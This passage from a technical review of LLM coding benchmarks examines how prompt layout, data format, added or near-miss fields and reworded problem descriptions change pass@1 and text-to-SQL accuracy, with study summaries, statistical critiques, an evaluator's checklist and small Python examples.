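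Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, built a stricter check. They had a model rewrite the descriptions of 24 classic algorithm problems, such as colouring a graph with three colours, without changing the correct answers. The model kept rewriting until a panel of four other models failed or it reached ten rounds. This search favours broken descriptions, since leaving out a necessary fact is an easy way to make all four models fail.

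To prevent this, every rewrite had to pass every check in what Sayeedi and colleagues call a validity gate. The gate runs the reference solution on each worked example, tests any added constraint against all the original inputs, and scans the text for changes to the limits or the input and output format. A model outside the panel must also solve the rewritten problem and pass its basic tests, a step known as round-trip solving. Another model then scores the text from 0 to 5. The text must get at least 4 for clarity and for completeness, 5 for faithfulness to the original, and at least 3 for naturalness.

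Three student programmers then read 480 of the accepted rewrites. By majority vote, they judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful to the original, and the researchers removed these. If the unread rewrites have the same error rate, about 70 unfaithful ones remain among the benchmark's 2,114 descriptions.

That error rate is too low to explain the main result. Between the original descriptions and the final rewrites, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the problems with fast algorithms and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the others. The final rewrites may contain more faults than the average rewrite, because the search selected for failure, but they would need several times as many to account for drops of 20 to 30 points. A 4% error rate would be a serious problem if the drop were six points.

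This method must be adapted for format variants. The students had to mark a rewrite as unfaithful if it changed the input or output format, which would rule out every such variant. Reviewers could instead judge whether the same data, written in each format, should lead to the same answer.

Success in round-trip solving is good evidence that the description contains enough information, but a failure may only mean that the solving model is sensitive to the new format. Discarding every failed variant would remove the cases that the evaluator wants to measure, so it is better to inspect the failures by hand.

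A set of correct variants can still reward the wrong behaviour if every edit changes the answer. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a formal specification matches a plain-English requirement. The usual way to create mismatches is to damage correct specifications, so a model could do well by reporting a mismatch whenever a specification looked edited.

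Amster and colleagues therefore added controls, which are edited specifications with the same meaning as the originals. These make up 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs. For two of the four formal languages, software proved that each control was equivalent to the original. For the other two, the researchers used only rewriting rules that preserve the meaning of any statement, such as adding a double negation.

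The controls were harder than the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in a single step with a list of harmless rewrites in its prompt, correctly accepted 70% to 92% of the unedited specifications and 64% to 82% of the controls, depending on the language.

The `valid` field is an example of the same idea in a coding benchmark. In the requirement variant, the description says to skip trips whose `valid` field is false, and the right answer is 50. The control has the same trips, but its description says the field is for record-keeping and doesn't affect the average, so the right answer is 60. A model that skips those trips whenever a field is named `valid` passes the first task and fails the second.

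### A checklist for someone else's variants

- Find the sentence that states the change. It should cover the output as well as the input.
- Pick a few tests and work out the answers by hand from the new description, without looking at the conversion code.
- Look for old units, field names or limits in the prompt, especially in the worked examples.
- Find out how the old reference solution does on the new tests. It should pass them all after a meaning-preserving change and fail at least some after an interface or requirement change.
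- If a task has several correct answers, make sure the grader accepts all of them.
- Count the tasks that dropped out, and check that the original score comes from the same tasks as the new one.
- Check whether a model's success or failure decided which variants to keep. Keeping those that models fail exaggerates the effect of the change, and keeping only those that a model solves can hide it.
- Look for a human review of a random sample, and compare the share of faulty variants with the size of the reported drop.
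- If the study claims that models notice changed requirements, look for controls in which a similar edit leaves the answer alone.

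## Changing the prompt's layout while the program wanted stays the same

Changing only the prompt's layout, with the data kept the same, usually shifts the scores of recent models that write whole programs by a few points, though it shifted the scores of some older ones by twenty or more. An evaluator needs to measure this effect before attributing a drop in score to nested records or distances in miles.

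Take the task of counting water levels above a limit. Its prompt could use Markdown, which marks headings with number signs:

```
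## Instructions
Write count_above(limit, readings). Return how many readings exceed limit.
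## Example
count_above(10, [4, 12, 30]) returns 2
```

Or it could put the same text in JSON:

```
{"instructions": "Write count_above(limit, readings). Return how many readings exceed limit.",
 "example": "count_above(10, [4, 12, 30]) returns 2"}
```

Both prompts describe the same function, and the harness calls it with the same values, so the change preserves meaning. The JSON appears only in the prompt. A program that had to read its data from JSON would need different code.

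### The worst case in ReCode

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early and broad test, applies more than 30 automatic edits to prompts from HumanEval and MBPP. Some change only the layout, for example by adding blank lines, replacing spaces with tabs or splitting a long line in two. Others misspell or paraphrase the description, or rename the function. In one task, the model CodeGen-16B had to write a function that removes lowercase letters from a string. Its code was correct when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but converted the whole string to lower case when the name was `removeLowercase`.

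Many of the edits are random, so ReCode makes several altered copies of each prompt and looks at the worst result. It has three measures, which are simplest when the model writes one program per prompt:

- **Robust Pass** is the share of tasks that the model solves on every altered copy.
- **Robust Drop** is the fall from ordinary pass@1 to Robust Pass, as a fraction of pass@1.
- **Robust Relative** is the share of tasks that flip on at least one altered copy, meaning that they go from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

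Suppose a model solves eight of ten tasks, and each task has five altered copies. The model still solves every copy of five of those eight tasks, and it solves one copy of one task it originally failed. Robust Pass is 50%, and Robust Drop is (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%. Robust Relative is 40% because the result changed on at least one copy for four of the ten tasks, three from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

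The model writes n programs for each altered copy of a prompt. Attempt i counts as correct only if the i-th program is correct for every copy. The usual pass@k formula then gives Robust Pass@k, with c as the number of correct attempts.

These measures can make a model look more sensitive than it is. If a model samples its output and solves a task 90% of the time, it has only a 59% chance of solving it five times in a row, even if all five prompts are identical. Faulty edits also have a larger effect, because one in five is enough to fail the task. Human annotators judged that over 90% of ReCode's altered prompts kept their meaning, so some may not have.

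### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) varies the layout of the whole prompt. It tests two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on HumanEval in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (a notation of indented names and values). The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Layout | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106-preview |
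|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.2 ± 4.0 | 37.2 ± 3.8 | 76.2 ± 4.8 | 82.9 ± 4.4 |
| Markdown | 54.3 ± 4.7 | 48.2 ± 4.4 | 75.6 ± 4.8 | 86.6 ± 4.1 |
| YAML | 42.7 ± 4.1 | 37.2 ± 3.8 | 68.3 ± 4.9 | 85.4 ± 4.2 |
| JSON | 59.8 ± 4.9 | 57.9 ± 4.8 | 22.0 ± 2.5 | 86.6 ± 4.1 |

He and colleagues don't define their ± values, which don't match ordinary confidence intervals. Scores of 40.2% and 59.8% are equally far from 50%, so their intervals should be equally wide. A conventional 95% interval for a score of 40% on 164 tasks is about ±7.5 points.

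Even with wider intervals, the effect on GPT-3.5 is large. Moving from plain text to JSON raised the first version's score by almost 20 points, or 32 tasks. For GPT-4-1106-preview, the best and worst layouts were only six tasks apart, and this was the only HumanEval comparison that was not statistically significant.

The 22.0% for GPT-4-32k in JSON is a poor measure of how well it programs, because in most of its replies the model reasoned about the task in ordinary text and stopped before writing any code. An evaluator would discover this by reading a handful of failed replies, but the score alone looks like a collapse in ability. Scoring can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt, and a later section examines the claim that much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring.

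No layout was best on every benchmark, even for a single model. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher on HumanEval with Markdown prompts than with plain text. But on FIND, where the model has to reconstruct a function from five examples of its inputs and outputs, it scored 15.9 with plain text and 5.2 with Markdown.

Some of these differences may come from content. He and colleagues meant to keep the content identical, but the templates they print for a task on finding names in financial documents don't quite match. The YAML version leaves out the instruction for documents that contain no names. If the HumanEval templates have similar gaps, the score differences in the table are partly due to missing instructions.

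A newer experiment controlled the wording more tightly. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) used a program to split each HumanEval prompt into parts, such as the description and the examples, and put the parts into JSON, Markdown and YAML, leaving even the spelling mistakes unchanged. GPT-4o then attempted every task ten times in each version, with its default settings. It averaged 90.1% in JSON, 89.0% in Markdown, 88.6% on the original prompts and 87.3% in YAML. None of these differences was significant.

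The score was much lower, at 74.8%, on a fifth version, in which a small model, Mistral-7B, had rewritten the descriptions to make them clearer. Thureck and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have suited Mistral-7B better than GPT-4o. It seems at least as likely that Mistral-7B left out facts or got them wrong, because the number of tasks that GPT-4o failed all ten times rose from 6 to 30. Missing or wrong facts would cause such repeated failures, and the researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites.

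GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these experiments. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira and Garcia (2026) added a quality requirement to each HumanEval prompt, either as a prose paragraph or as JSON with the same content. Each figure below is the average pass@1 over ten wordings of the requirement.

| Quality requirement | Prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 94.5% | 93.4% |
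| Error handling | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Avoiding poor code structure | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Readability | 96.8% | 96.6% |

None of the four differences was significant, and the largest was 1.3 points. Changing the requirement's content had a larger effect in one case. When the prose paragraph on error handling replaced a one-line version, the pass rate on a larger set of tests fell from 81.0% to 76.0%. Pereira and Garcia suspect that the extra checks in the programs conflicted with tests that require an exact output.

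The result is narrower than its headline comparison implies, because only the added requirement changed from prose to JSON, while the task kept the same form in both conditions. Together with the GPT-4o results, it still suggests that a 20-point layout effect on HumanEval is a feature of older models.

### A hundred templates and the ranking of models

Comparing four layouts can miss an unusually bad one. In *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried 100 prompt templates for each of eight tasks on ten open models. A template is the fixed text around every problem. They used GPT-4o to generate small changes to the template's wording, section names, capitalization and dividing lines, and checked that the meaning stayed similar.

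The tasks were predicting what a program does, writing tests and spotting defects. The researchers left out HumanEval and MBPP because the prompts in those benchmarks are too simple to vary much. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about writing programs from a description.

Some tiny changes had large effects. Putting the heading "Program under test" in capitals raised CodeGemma-7B's score on one test-writing task from 0.25 to 0.38. On another test-writing task, rewording one short instruction cut CodeLlama-13B's score from 0.78 to 0.46 but raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55.

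The summary figures are less dramatic than they first appear. In 24% of the 80 combinations of model and task, the original template's score was more than one standard deviation from the average over all templates. Pan, Hu and colleagues count this as substantial variation, but about 32% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie that far out, so the original templates were fairly typical. This measure also can't show how wide the spread is. A better sign of a wide spread is that the best template beat the original by more than 10% of the original's score in 39% of the combinations, although the best of a hundred templates will always look good beside a typical one.

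Rankings matter most to someone choosing a model. The researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, to measure how well the templates agreed on the order of the ten models. It was between 0.83 and 0.94 for seven of the eight tasks. It was only 0.30 for spotting defects, but that task has two possible answers, and the scores printed in the paper are between 0.42 and 0.58, which is too close to guessing for the models to have a stable order.

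Similar models changed rank more often. Among the three sizes of CodeLlama, W fell to 0.61 on one test-writing task and 0.49 on another, so changing only the template sometimes put a smaller version ahead of a larger one.

An evaluator can't solve this by finding one template that works well for every model. Pan, Hu and colleagues listed each model's ten best templates and, for each pair of models, divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. The average ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the task, and two random lists of ten would score about 0.05.

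### Typing errors, vaguer words and squeezed code

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared HumanEval with 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, whose descriptions are much longer. They altered the prompts in three ways and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

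| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and formatting noise | −1.05 | −0.4 |
| Vaguer words and less informative names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |

(The paper's text gives −1.5 for the first HumanEval figure, but the scores of the ten models average out to −1.05.)

Only the first row is close to a pure change of layout, and its effect is small on both benchmarks. The 7-point loss in the second row comes partly from new function names. When the researchers made the description vaguer but kept the function's name, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3%, slightly above its original 95.7%. With the new names it scored 89.0%. Part of this loss would be a grading artefact if the test harness sometimes called the function by its old name. The change in the third row can alter the task itself, since a program may need the missing requirement.

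Layout also matters when the prompt contains code. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave ten models programs with a missing middle section to fill in. In one version, they removed all the indentation, line breaks and spaces that the programming language doesn't need. This makes code very hard for people to read, but no model's score fell by more than 4.2 points in C++, C#, Java or Python, and none of the drops was significant. Some scores rose significantly, including GPT-4o's in Python, which went from 66.4% to 71.5%. In Python, the researchers could remove only spaces, because indentation and line breaks are part of the language.

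Removing just one kind of formatting sometimes lowered scores more than removing all of it. Gemini 1.5 scored 67.9% in Java both with full formatting and with none, but 62.8% when only the line breaks were missing. Pan, Sun and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rarer in training data, which would mean that how familiar a layout is matters more than how tidy it is.

### Formulas that look different but mean the same

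A prompt can also keep its layout but state a formula differently. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, rewrote formulas without changing their meaning. In one example, the task is to find all b-digit numbers x that are the b-th power of a natural number a, and the prompt includes the equation x = aᵇ. Adding b to both sides gives x + b = aᵇ + b. GPT-4o handled the first version correctly but computed x as aᵇ + b for the second.

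Sarker and colleagues call a model syntactically robust if equivalent formulas lead it to write equivalent programs. To measure this, they make a set of equivalent formulas for a prompt, have the model write a program for each, and calculate the share of programs that behave exactly like a correct reference program. If 6 of 10 rewritten formulas lead to such a program, the robustness is 60%.

Adding a step that simplifies each formula before the model receives it raised robustness from 54.05% to 74.42%. The model was the same, so many of the failures came from how the formula was written.

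The remaining failures are harder to interpret because the robustness measure compares a model's programs with a correct one, so a model that can't solve the task even with the original formula also gets a low score. The researchers found lower robustness on prompts that require mathematical reasoning. For example, given a formula for the force between two bodies, computing the work needed to move one of them requires an integral, while computing the force only requires copying the formula into code.

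Rewritten formulas are also a harder test than new headings, because the model has to do algebra to undo the rewriting. A lower score on rewritten formulas can therefore mean that the model is bad at algebra, whereas moving a description into JSON requires no new calculation.

### Does repeating the information protect the model?

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between their two benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench problem usually repeats the same information in its description, limits, input format, and sample inputs and outputs. If one part becomes unclear, the model can rely on the others.

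One example asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. An edit deletes the words "distinct positive". Read literally, the edited problem has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as you like. But the sample with n = 5 and k = 4 still has the answer 18, from 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and a model can infer the missing condition from it.

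The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's next word. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the input format and samples, which the edits did not change. This fits the explanation, but attention weights are weak evidence of what a model used to solve a problem.

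Sample inputs alone can't explain the difference, because HumanEval has them too. Thureck and colleagues counted examples in 97.6% of its prompts.

A bigger problem with comparing the average changes is that they combine tasks lost with tasks gained. After the change to vaguer words, a model lost on average 19.5 of the HumanEval tasks it had solved before and gained 7.9 others. On LiveCodeBench it lost 43.0 and gained 41.1. The models had originally solved an average of 120 tasks on HumanEval and about 258 on LiveCodeBench, so they lost nearly the same share of their solved tasks on both benchmarks, 16% and 17%. The net change on LiveCodeBench was close to zero because the models now solved a small fraction of the about 800 problems they had failed before.

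This doesn't refute the redundancy explanation. LiveCodeBench problems are harder, so changing the prompt may more easily turn a correct solution into a wrong one, and the extra information may have prevented larger losses. The explanation also has better support from prompts with a missing requirement, where the models lost 20% of their solved tasks on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench.

Akli and colleagues attribute many of the gains to the removal of misleading words. In one problem about exchanging currencies, a model worked through the countries in the wrong order until "currency" was changed to "resource". They also point out that 69 LiveCodeBench problems improved in at least two models after the change to vaguer words. But if the 411 total gains had fallen at random on the 1,055 problems, about 62 problems would have improved in two or more models, so the overall pattern looks much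 like chance, though misleading words may explain individual cases.

### Do older and smaller models move more?

More capable models seem less sensitive to layout. The best evidence is that changing the layout shifted GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval by about 20 points, GPT-4o's by about 3 and GPT-5.4's by about 1, although the three experiments changed different parts of the prompt. *ReCode* also found that larger models could do better in the worst case. In the experiment with squeezed code, the scores of GPT-3.5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 shifted most, by an average of 4 to 5 points per language, mostly upwards.

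That same experiment has counterexamples. The score of MagiCoder, which has 6.7 billion parameters, moved by about half a point on average, while GPT-4o's moved by 2.6. In tests by Akli and colleagues, formatting noise lowered GPT-5-mini's HumanEval score by 3.0 points and did not change CodeLlama-7B's. Removing a requirement lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 9.7 points each, and CodeLlama-7B's by 7.9.

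Pan, Hu and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's ability and its sensitivity to templates. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because they measured sensitivity as the distance between the original template's score and the average score. A model whose scores vary widely across templates would seem insensitive by this measure if its original template scored near the average.

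Their follow-up with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is more useful. They chose nine altered templates partly because these had changed the open models' scores a lot. On six of the eight tasks, the best template improved the new models' scores by at most 4.2%. Some gains were far larger on the other two tasks, spotting defects and writing tests from bug reports, so how much the template affects a model's score can depend on the task.

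HumanEval may also make newer models look less sensitive to layout than they are. It has been public since 2021, and a model that has memorized a solution from its training data can reproduce it however the prompt is laid out. A model that already scores 96% can gain at most 4 percentage points from a better layout.

A model's age and size don't predict the effect of layout well enough to replace measuring it. The safest baseline is to run the original tasks in several layouts on the model under test, with the same harness. If those scores range from 78% to 81%, a score of 77% after nesting the input data could easily be a layout effect, while a score of 60% would need another explanation. When the data change, the layout should stay as similar as possible, because nested records already change the look of the prompt by making the worked examples longer.

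## Adding fields to the input

Adding fields that a task never uses can lower a model's score. The best controlled evidence comes from models that write database queries. Adding a few unrelated columns to the database tables lowered their scores by 1 to 3 percentage points. Adding columns that closely resembled the right one lowered the scores of older models by 7 to 34 points.

### How an extra field causes a failure

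In the average-speed task, each trip has a distance and a number of hours. An extra field can break a solution in four ways.

The model may use an added field simply because it is there. Given a `vehicle_id`, it may calculate each vehicle's speed and average the results. For the usual two trips this gives 50 km/h, which is correct only because both vehicles travelled at 50 km/h. If the second trip covers 90 km in its hour, the right answer is 190 / 3, or about 63.3 km/h, but this program returns 70.

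The model may also confuse the new field with one that has a similar name. Suppose each trip now includes the planned distance as well, and the task asks for the average speed over the distance actually driven:

```
def average_speed(trips):
    km = sum(t["planned_km"] for t in trips)      # wrong field
    hours = sum(t["hours"] for t in trips)
    return km / hours

average_speed([{"planned_km": 120, "distance_km": 100, "hours": 2},
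               {"planned_km": 60, "distance_km": 50, "hours": 1}])
```

This returns 60 instead of 50 and raises no error. With planned distances of 90 and 60 km, it would have returned 50 and passed the test. An evaluator can look for both mistakes by changing only the values of the unused field and running the program again. If the output changes, the program depends on a field it should ignore.

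A third kind of program reads records by position, which an added field can break, as shown earlier. The fourth kind rejects any field it doesn't recognise:

```
def average_speed(trips):
    for t in trips:
        if set(t) != {"distance_km", "hours"}:
            raise ValueError("unexpected fields")
    return sum(t["distance_km"] for t in trips) / sum(t["hours"] for t in trips)
```

Given trips with a `vehicle_id`, this program stops with an error, although it has all the data it needs.

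The first two failures can occur only if the prompt mentions the field. The other two are more likely when the field appears only in the hidden tests, because a model given three fields in the prompt will usually write code for three. An evaluator can measure these two without calling the model again by adding the field to the test inputs and rerunning the programs the model wrote for the original prompt. None of this applies to a field that changes the rule, such as `valid`, because the program has to use it.

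### Columns and tables that a query doesn't need

SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. In a text-to-SQL task, the model must write a query that answers a question, given the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the same result as a reference query. SQL queries normally refer to columns by name, so a column's position and any unknown fields rarely affect the result. Experiments that add columns therefore mostly measure whether the extra names mislead the model.

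In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) started from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large, realistic databases. They changed the schema in ten ways and kept every question fixed. To add columns, they had GPT-3.5 propose names that suited the table but didn't repeat the meaning of an existing column, then inserted the new columns at random positions. Each question got 5.9 on average. To add tables, they took one to three irrelevant ones from the same database.

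Neither addition changes the correct query, nor does removing columns the query doesn't use. Renaming a column or table changes the correct query if that query uses the old name. The first four models below are small open models that the researchers had trained on BIRD's original examples. The figures are execution accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the schema | Correct query | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
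|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 | 59 | 55 | 58 | 44 | 47 |
| Columns added | Same | 57 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 46 |
| Unused columns removed | Same | 59 | 60 | 56 | 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Tables added | Same | 40 | 39 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Columns renamed | New names | 54 | 55 | 49 | 56 | 43 | 45 |
| Tables renamed | New names | 56 | 55 | 52 | 56 | 43 | 47 |

(When the researchers removed a column or table that the query needed, no correct query existed, so those cases have no execution accuracy.)

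Every model did slightly worse with added columns, and all but GPT-4 did slightly better with unused columns removed. The size of these effects is uncertain because the schemas weren't all tested on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the databases and drop any question whose reference query no longer ran, which left 1,068 questions for the original schema and 846 for the added columns. A difference of one to three points could come partly from which questions remained.

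The effect of added tables is too large for that explanation. The four trained models lost 18 to 20 points, while the two GPT models lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues read the failed queries and found that the trained models tended to join all the tables in the prompt, including irrelevant ones. The training examples had contained only the tables each query needed, so the models had probably learned to use every table in the prompt. Code Llama's execution accuracy with added tables rose from 40% to 58% after training that included all the kinds of schema change.

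GPT-4 may have been affected more than the table suggests. A wrong query can return the right result by luck, so the researchers also had people grade 200 answers for each condition. In that grading, GPT-4's score fell from 62% to 59% with added columns and to 56% with added tables. With 200 questions, even the larger drop could be due to chance.

### Columns that resemble the right one

The added columns in EvoSchema were meant to differ in meaning from the existing ones. Pi, Wang and colleagues had earlier tried to make added columns as confusing as possible in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (2022). To build their benchmark, ADVETA, annotators took each column that the questions mentioned and chose three to five closely related columns that were not equivalent to it, such as profits beside sales.

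One of its questions asks for the names and citizenships of the students with the top three scores. After the columns "Instructor Name" and "Grade" were added to the table, a model's query also returned the instructors' names and ranked the students by grade.

When extra columns were added to the input, the score of the model DuoRAT fell from 69.9% to 36.4% on one set of questions, and that of SQLova fell from 81.6% to 66.2% on a simpler set. On average, adding columns lowered scores by 25.6% of their original value, while renaming columns lowered them by 53.1%. These small, specialised models predate current language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

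*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Ma and Wang changed only columns that neither the question nor the query mentioned, and that scores fell by just 2.5 points on average. It therefore tested changes to columns that the query does use. Picard, then the best model on its base benchmark, fell from 73.0% to 56.5% when column names were replaced with synonyms, from 74.9% to 64.7% when they were abbreviated, and from 88.7% to 43.7% when the same content was given in another form, such as a birth year instead of an age. All three are interface changes, since the old query no longer works, and the third also requires the model to work out how to convert the data.

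Newer models can still fail because of parts of the schema they don't need. In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026) took the BIRD questions that Gemma-3-12B had answered correctly and used another model to search for changes that would make Gemma fail. Changing only the irrelevant parts of the schema made Gemma fail on 48% of these questions. This is a worst-case figure, because the search tried several changes per question and stopped at the first failure. As with ReCode's worst-case scores, chance may account for some of the failures.

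A near-miss field is a fair test only if the task still identifies the correct field. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, requires the new column to sit right next to the target, and whoever adds it must quote the words in the question that rule it out. It isn't enough that the original column comes first or has no qualifier in its name. By this standard, adding `planned_distance_km` beside `distance_km` would be unfair if the task only mentioned "distance", so the example above specifies the distance actually driven. An automatic check for duplicate names, like the one in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), can't detect two differently named columns that both fit the question.

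### Irrelevant clauses in coding problems

Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, added irrelevant information to the problem text instead of the data. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 100 LiveCodeBench problems in several ways. One kind of edit, modelled on the maths benchmark GSM-Symbolic, inserted constraints that were meant to be irrelevant, such as "input is a palindrome". Another made the worked examples confusing, for instance by shuffling their values. The paper also lists changing numbers as a method but gives no separate scores for it.

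The published results conflict. The summary table shows Qwen2.5-Coder gaining 6.0 points from the added constraints, but in the breakdown by difficulty its scores fell on easy, medium and hard problems. The summary figures also can't be ordinary pass@1, because one program for each of 100 problems would give a whole-number percentage, and Qwen's summary score is 65.03%. The scores below are calculated from the breakdown, assuming 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, a split that reproduces the published scores on the original problems.

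| Model | Original | Added constraints | Confusing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 26 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 77 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 42 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 43 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 36 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 17 | 31 |

By this calculation, the added constraints lowered every model's score. The confusing examples raised three scores by 6 to 12 points, while the summary table lists gains of 12 to 35. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had rewritten the problems, gained the most.

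Even the recalculated figures may be unreliable. For three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the medium and hard scores under added constraints are identical to the scores for a different kind of edit, which suggests a copying error.

A bigger problem is that many of the added constraints were probably relevant. If an added constraint guarantees that the input is a palindrome, a program may read only the first half, which is correct for the edited problem but fails the original tests. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how well each edit preserved the logic of the problem, on a scale where 10 is perfect. The changed examples averaged 6.71. The added constraints averaged 3.82, below the 4 to 5 that the rating guide describes as a major logical shift. In a separate experiment that reversed the problems' objectives, some tests still required the original answers, so several models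 failed with correct programs while another passed by ignoring the edit.

The study therefore can't show how much an irrelevant clause lowers pass@1. An evaluator repeating the study should use clauses that don't constrain the input, such as a note on which department collected the data.

### Code that expects columns the data don't have

Even without added fields, models sometimes write programs that reject unfamiliar data. In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 data-processing tasks, such as reading a file, filtering its rows and saving the result. A task counted as solved only if all three attempts passed. GPT-4.1 failed 98 tasks and Claude failed 113.

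Harikumar attributes about 20% of GPT-4.1's failures, or roughly 20 tasks, to wrong assumptions about the columns. In one example, the program required a column called `OrderID` that the file didn't contain. Claude had a related problem when a task asked it to validate the data. It wrote checks that stopped with an error on the actual file. Harikumar gives no count for Claude's failures of this kind.

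These failures show that recent models do write overly strict code, but not how often an added field would trigger the problem. The prompts were short, averaging roughly 100 to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-4.1, which leaves little room to list a file's columns, so the models may have had to guess them. In an older experiment, *Contextualized Data-Wrangling Code Generation in Computational Notebooks* (2024), a model without a sample of the output table guessed the column name `is_smoker` when the expected name was `smoke`.

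Output names were also the largest source of failure for GPT-4.1 in Harikumar's tests. In about 45% of its failures, the model named a column of counts something like `total` or `frequency` when the tests required `count`. Where the task didn't state the required name, these failures are artefacts of the grading.

### Separating a distracting field from a longer prompt

No published study appears to have added an unused field to the inputs of a general-purpose coding benchmark, such as HumanEval or LiveCodeBench, and measured the change in pass@1. The nearest work uses databases or tables. *RobuT* (2023), for instance, adds one or two columns to tables that a model must answer questions about.

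Measuring the effect of a new field requires a control for prompt length. The field adds text to the description and to every worked example, so the score may fall only because the model does worse with longer prompts. The EvoSchema experiments don't isolate the effect of length. Training on schemas with extra tables improved the scores, but it also gave the models practice with longer prompts.

Some evidence suggests that length alone does little harm at this scale. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model that had to find and copy one column among up to 60 others scored at or near the maximum at most table sizes. But copying a column is much easier than writing a program, so this result doesn't replace the control.

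The control is a version of the prompt with filler text of equal length. Four versions of the average-speed task separate the possible causes. The scores here are invented:

| Version | What the prompt gains | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 80% |
| Filler | Unrelated text | 79% |
| Neutral field | `vehicle_id` | 78% |
| Similar field | `planned_km` | 70% |

In this example, the extra length lowers the score by one point, the presence of another field lowers it by one more, and that field's resemblance to the right one lowers it by eight. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a ten-point drop, but not how much each factor contributed.

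The three longer versions should have the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The filler should go where the new field would go, for example as a comment beside each worked example, because a model may handle text differently at the start and in the middle of a prompt. It should contain no numbers, instructions or field names. A single piece of filler may happen to be distracting, so it is safer to use several and average the results.

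The hidden tests should contain the new field only in the two versions whose prompts mention it. All four versions should specify the distance actually driven, so the task's wording stays the same.

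## Rearranging the input: arguments, text streams and nested records

A program that receives its data as a text stream or nested records has more to do before it can start on the problem than one that receives ready-made arguments. It is still unclear how much this extra work lowers current models' scores. On one benchmark, scores on function-style and standard-input problems differ by 29 points, but the two groups contain different problems. When researchers converted the same problems from one format to the other, scores fell by about three points, and much of that drop may have had other causes.

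### One task in three arrangements

Suppose each measuring station on a river has a list of water levels, and the task is to count the quiet stations, where no reading exceeds a limit. A station without readings counts as quiet. The function needs one line:

```
def quiet_stations(limit, stations):
    return sum(all(r <= limit for r in s) for s in stations)

quiet_stations(10, [[4, 12, 30], [], [7, 9]])    # 2
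```

On standard input, the same data could have the limit on the first line, the number of stations on the second, and then one line per station:

```
10
3
4 12 30

7 9
```

The program becomes:

```
limit = int(input())
n = int(input())
stations = [list(map(int, input().split())) for _ in range(n)]
print(sum(all(r <= limit for r in s) for s in stations))
```

The last line does the same computation as the function. The lines above it split the text at the spaces, turn the pieces into numbers, rebuild the list of lists and stop in the right place. Each of these jobs can go wrong:

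| What the program does wrong | What it prints |
|---|---|
| Treats every line after the limit as a station, including the line with the count | 3 |
| Skips blank lines, so the empty station disappears | 1 |
| Compares the values as text, where 7 comes after 10 | 1 |
| Asks for the limit with `input("Limit: ")` | Limit: 2 |
| Defines the function but never calls it | Nothing |

None of these programs stops with an error, so the harness records a wrong answer.

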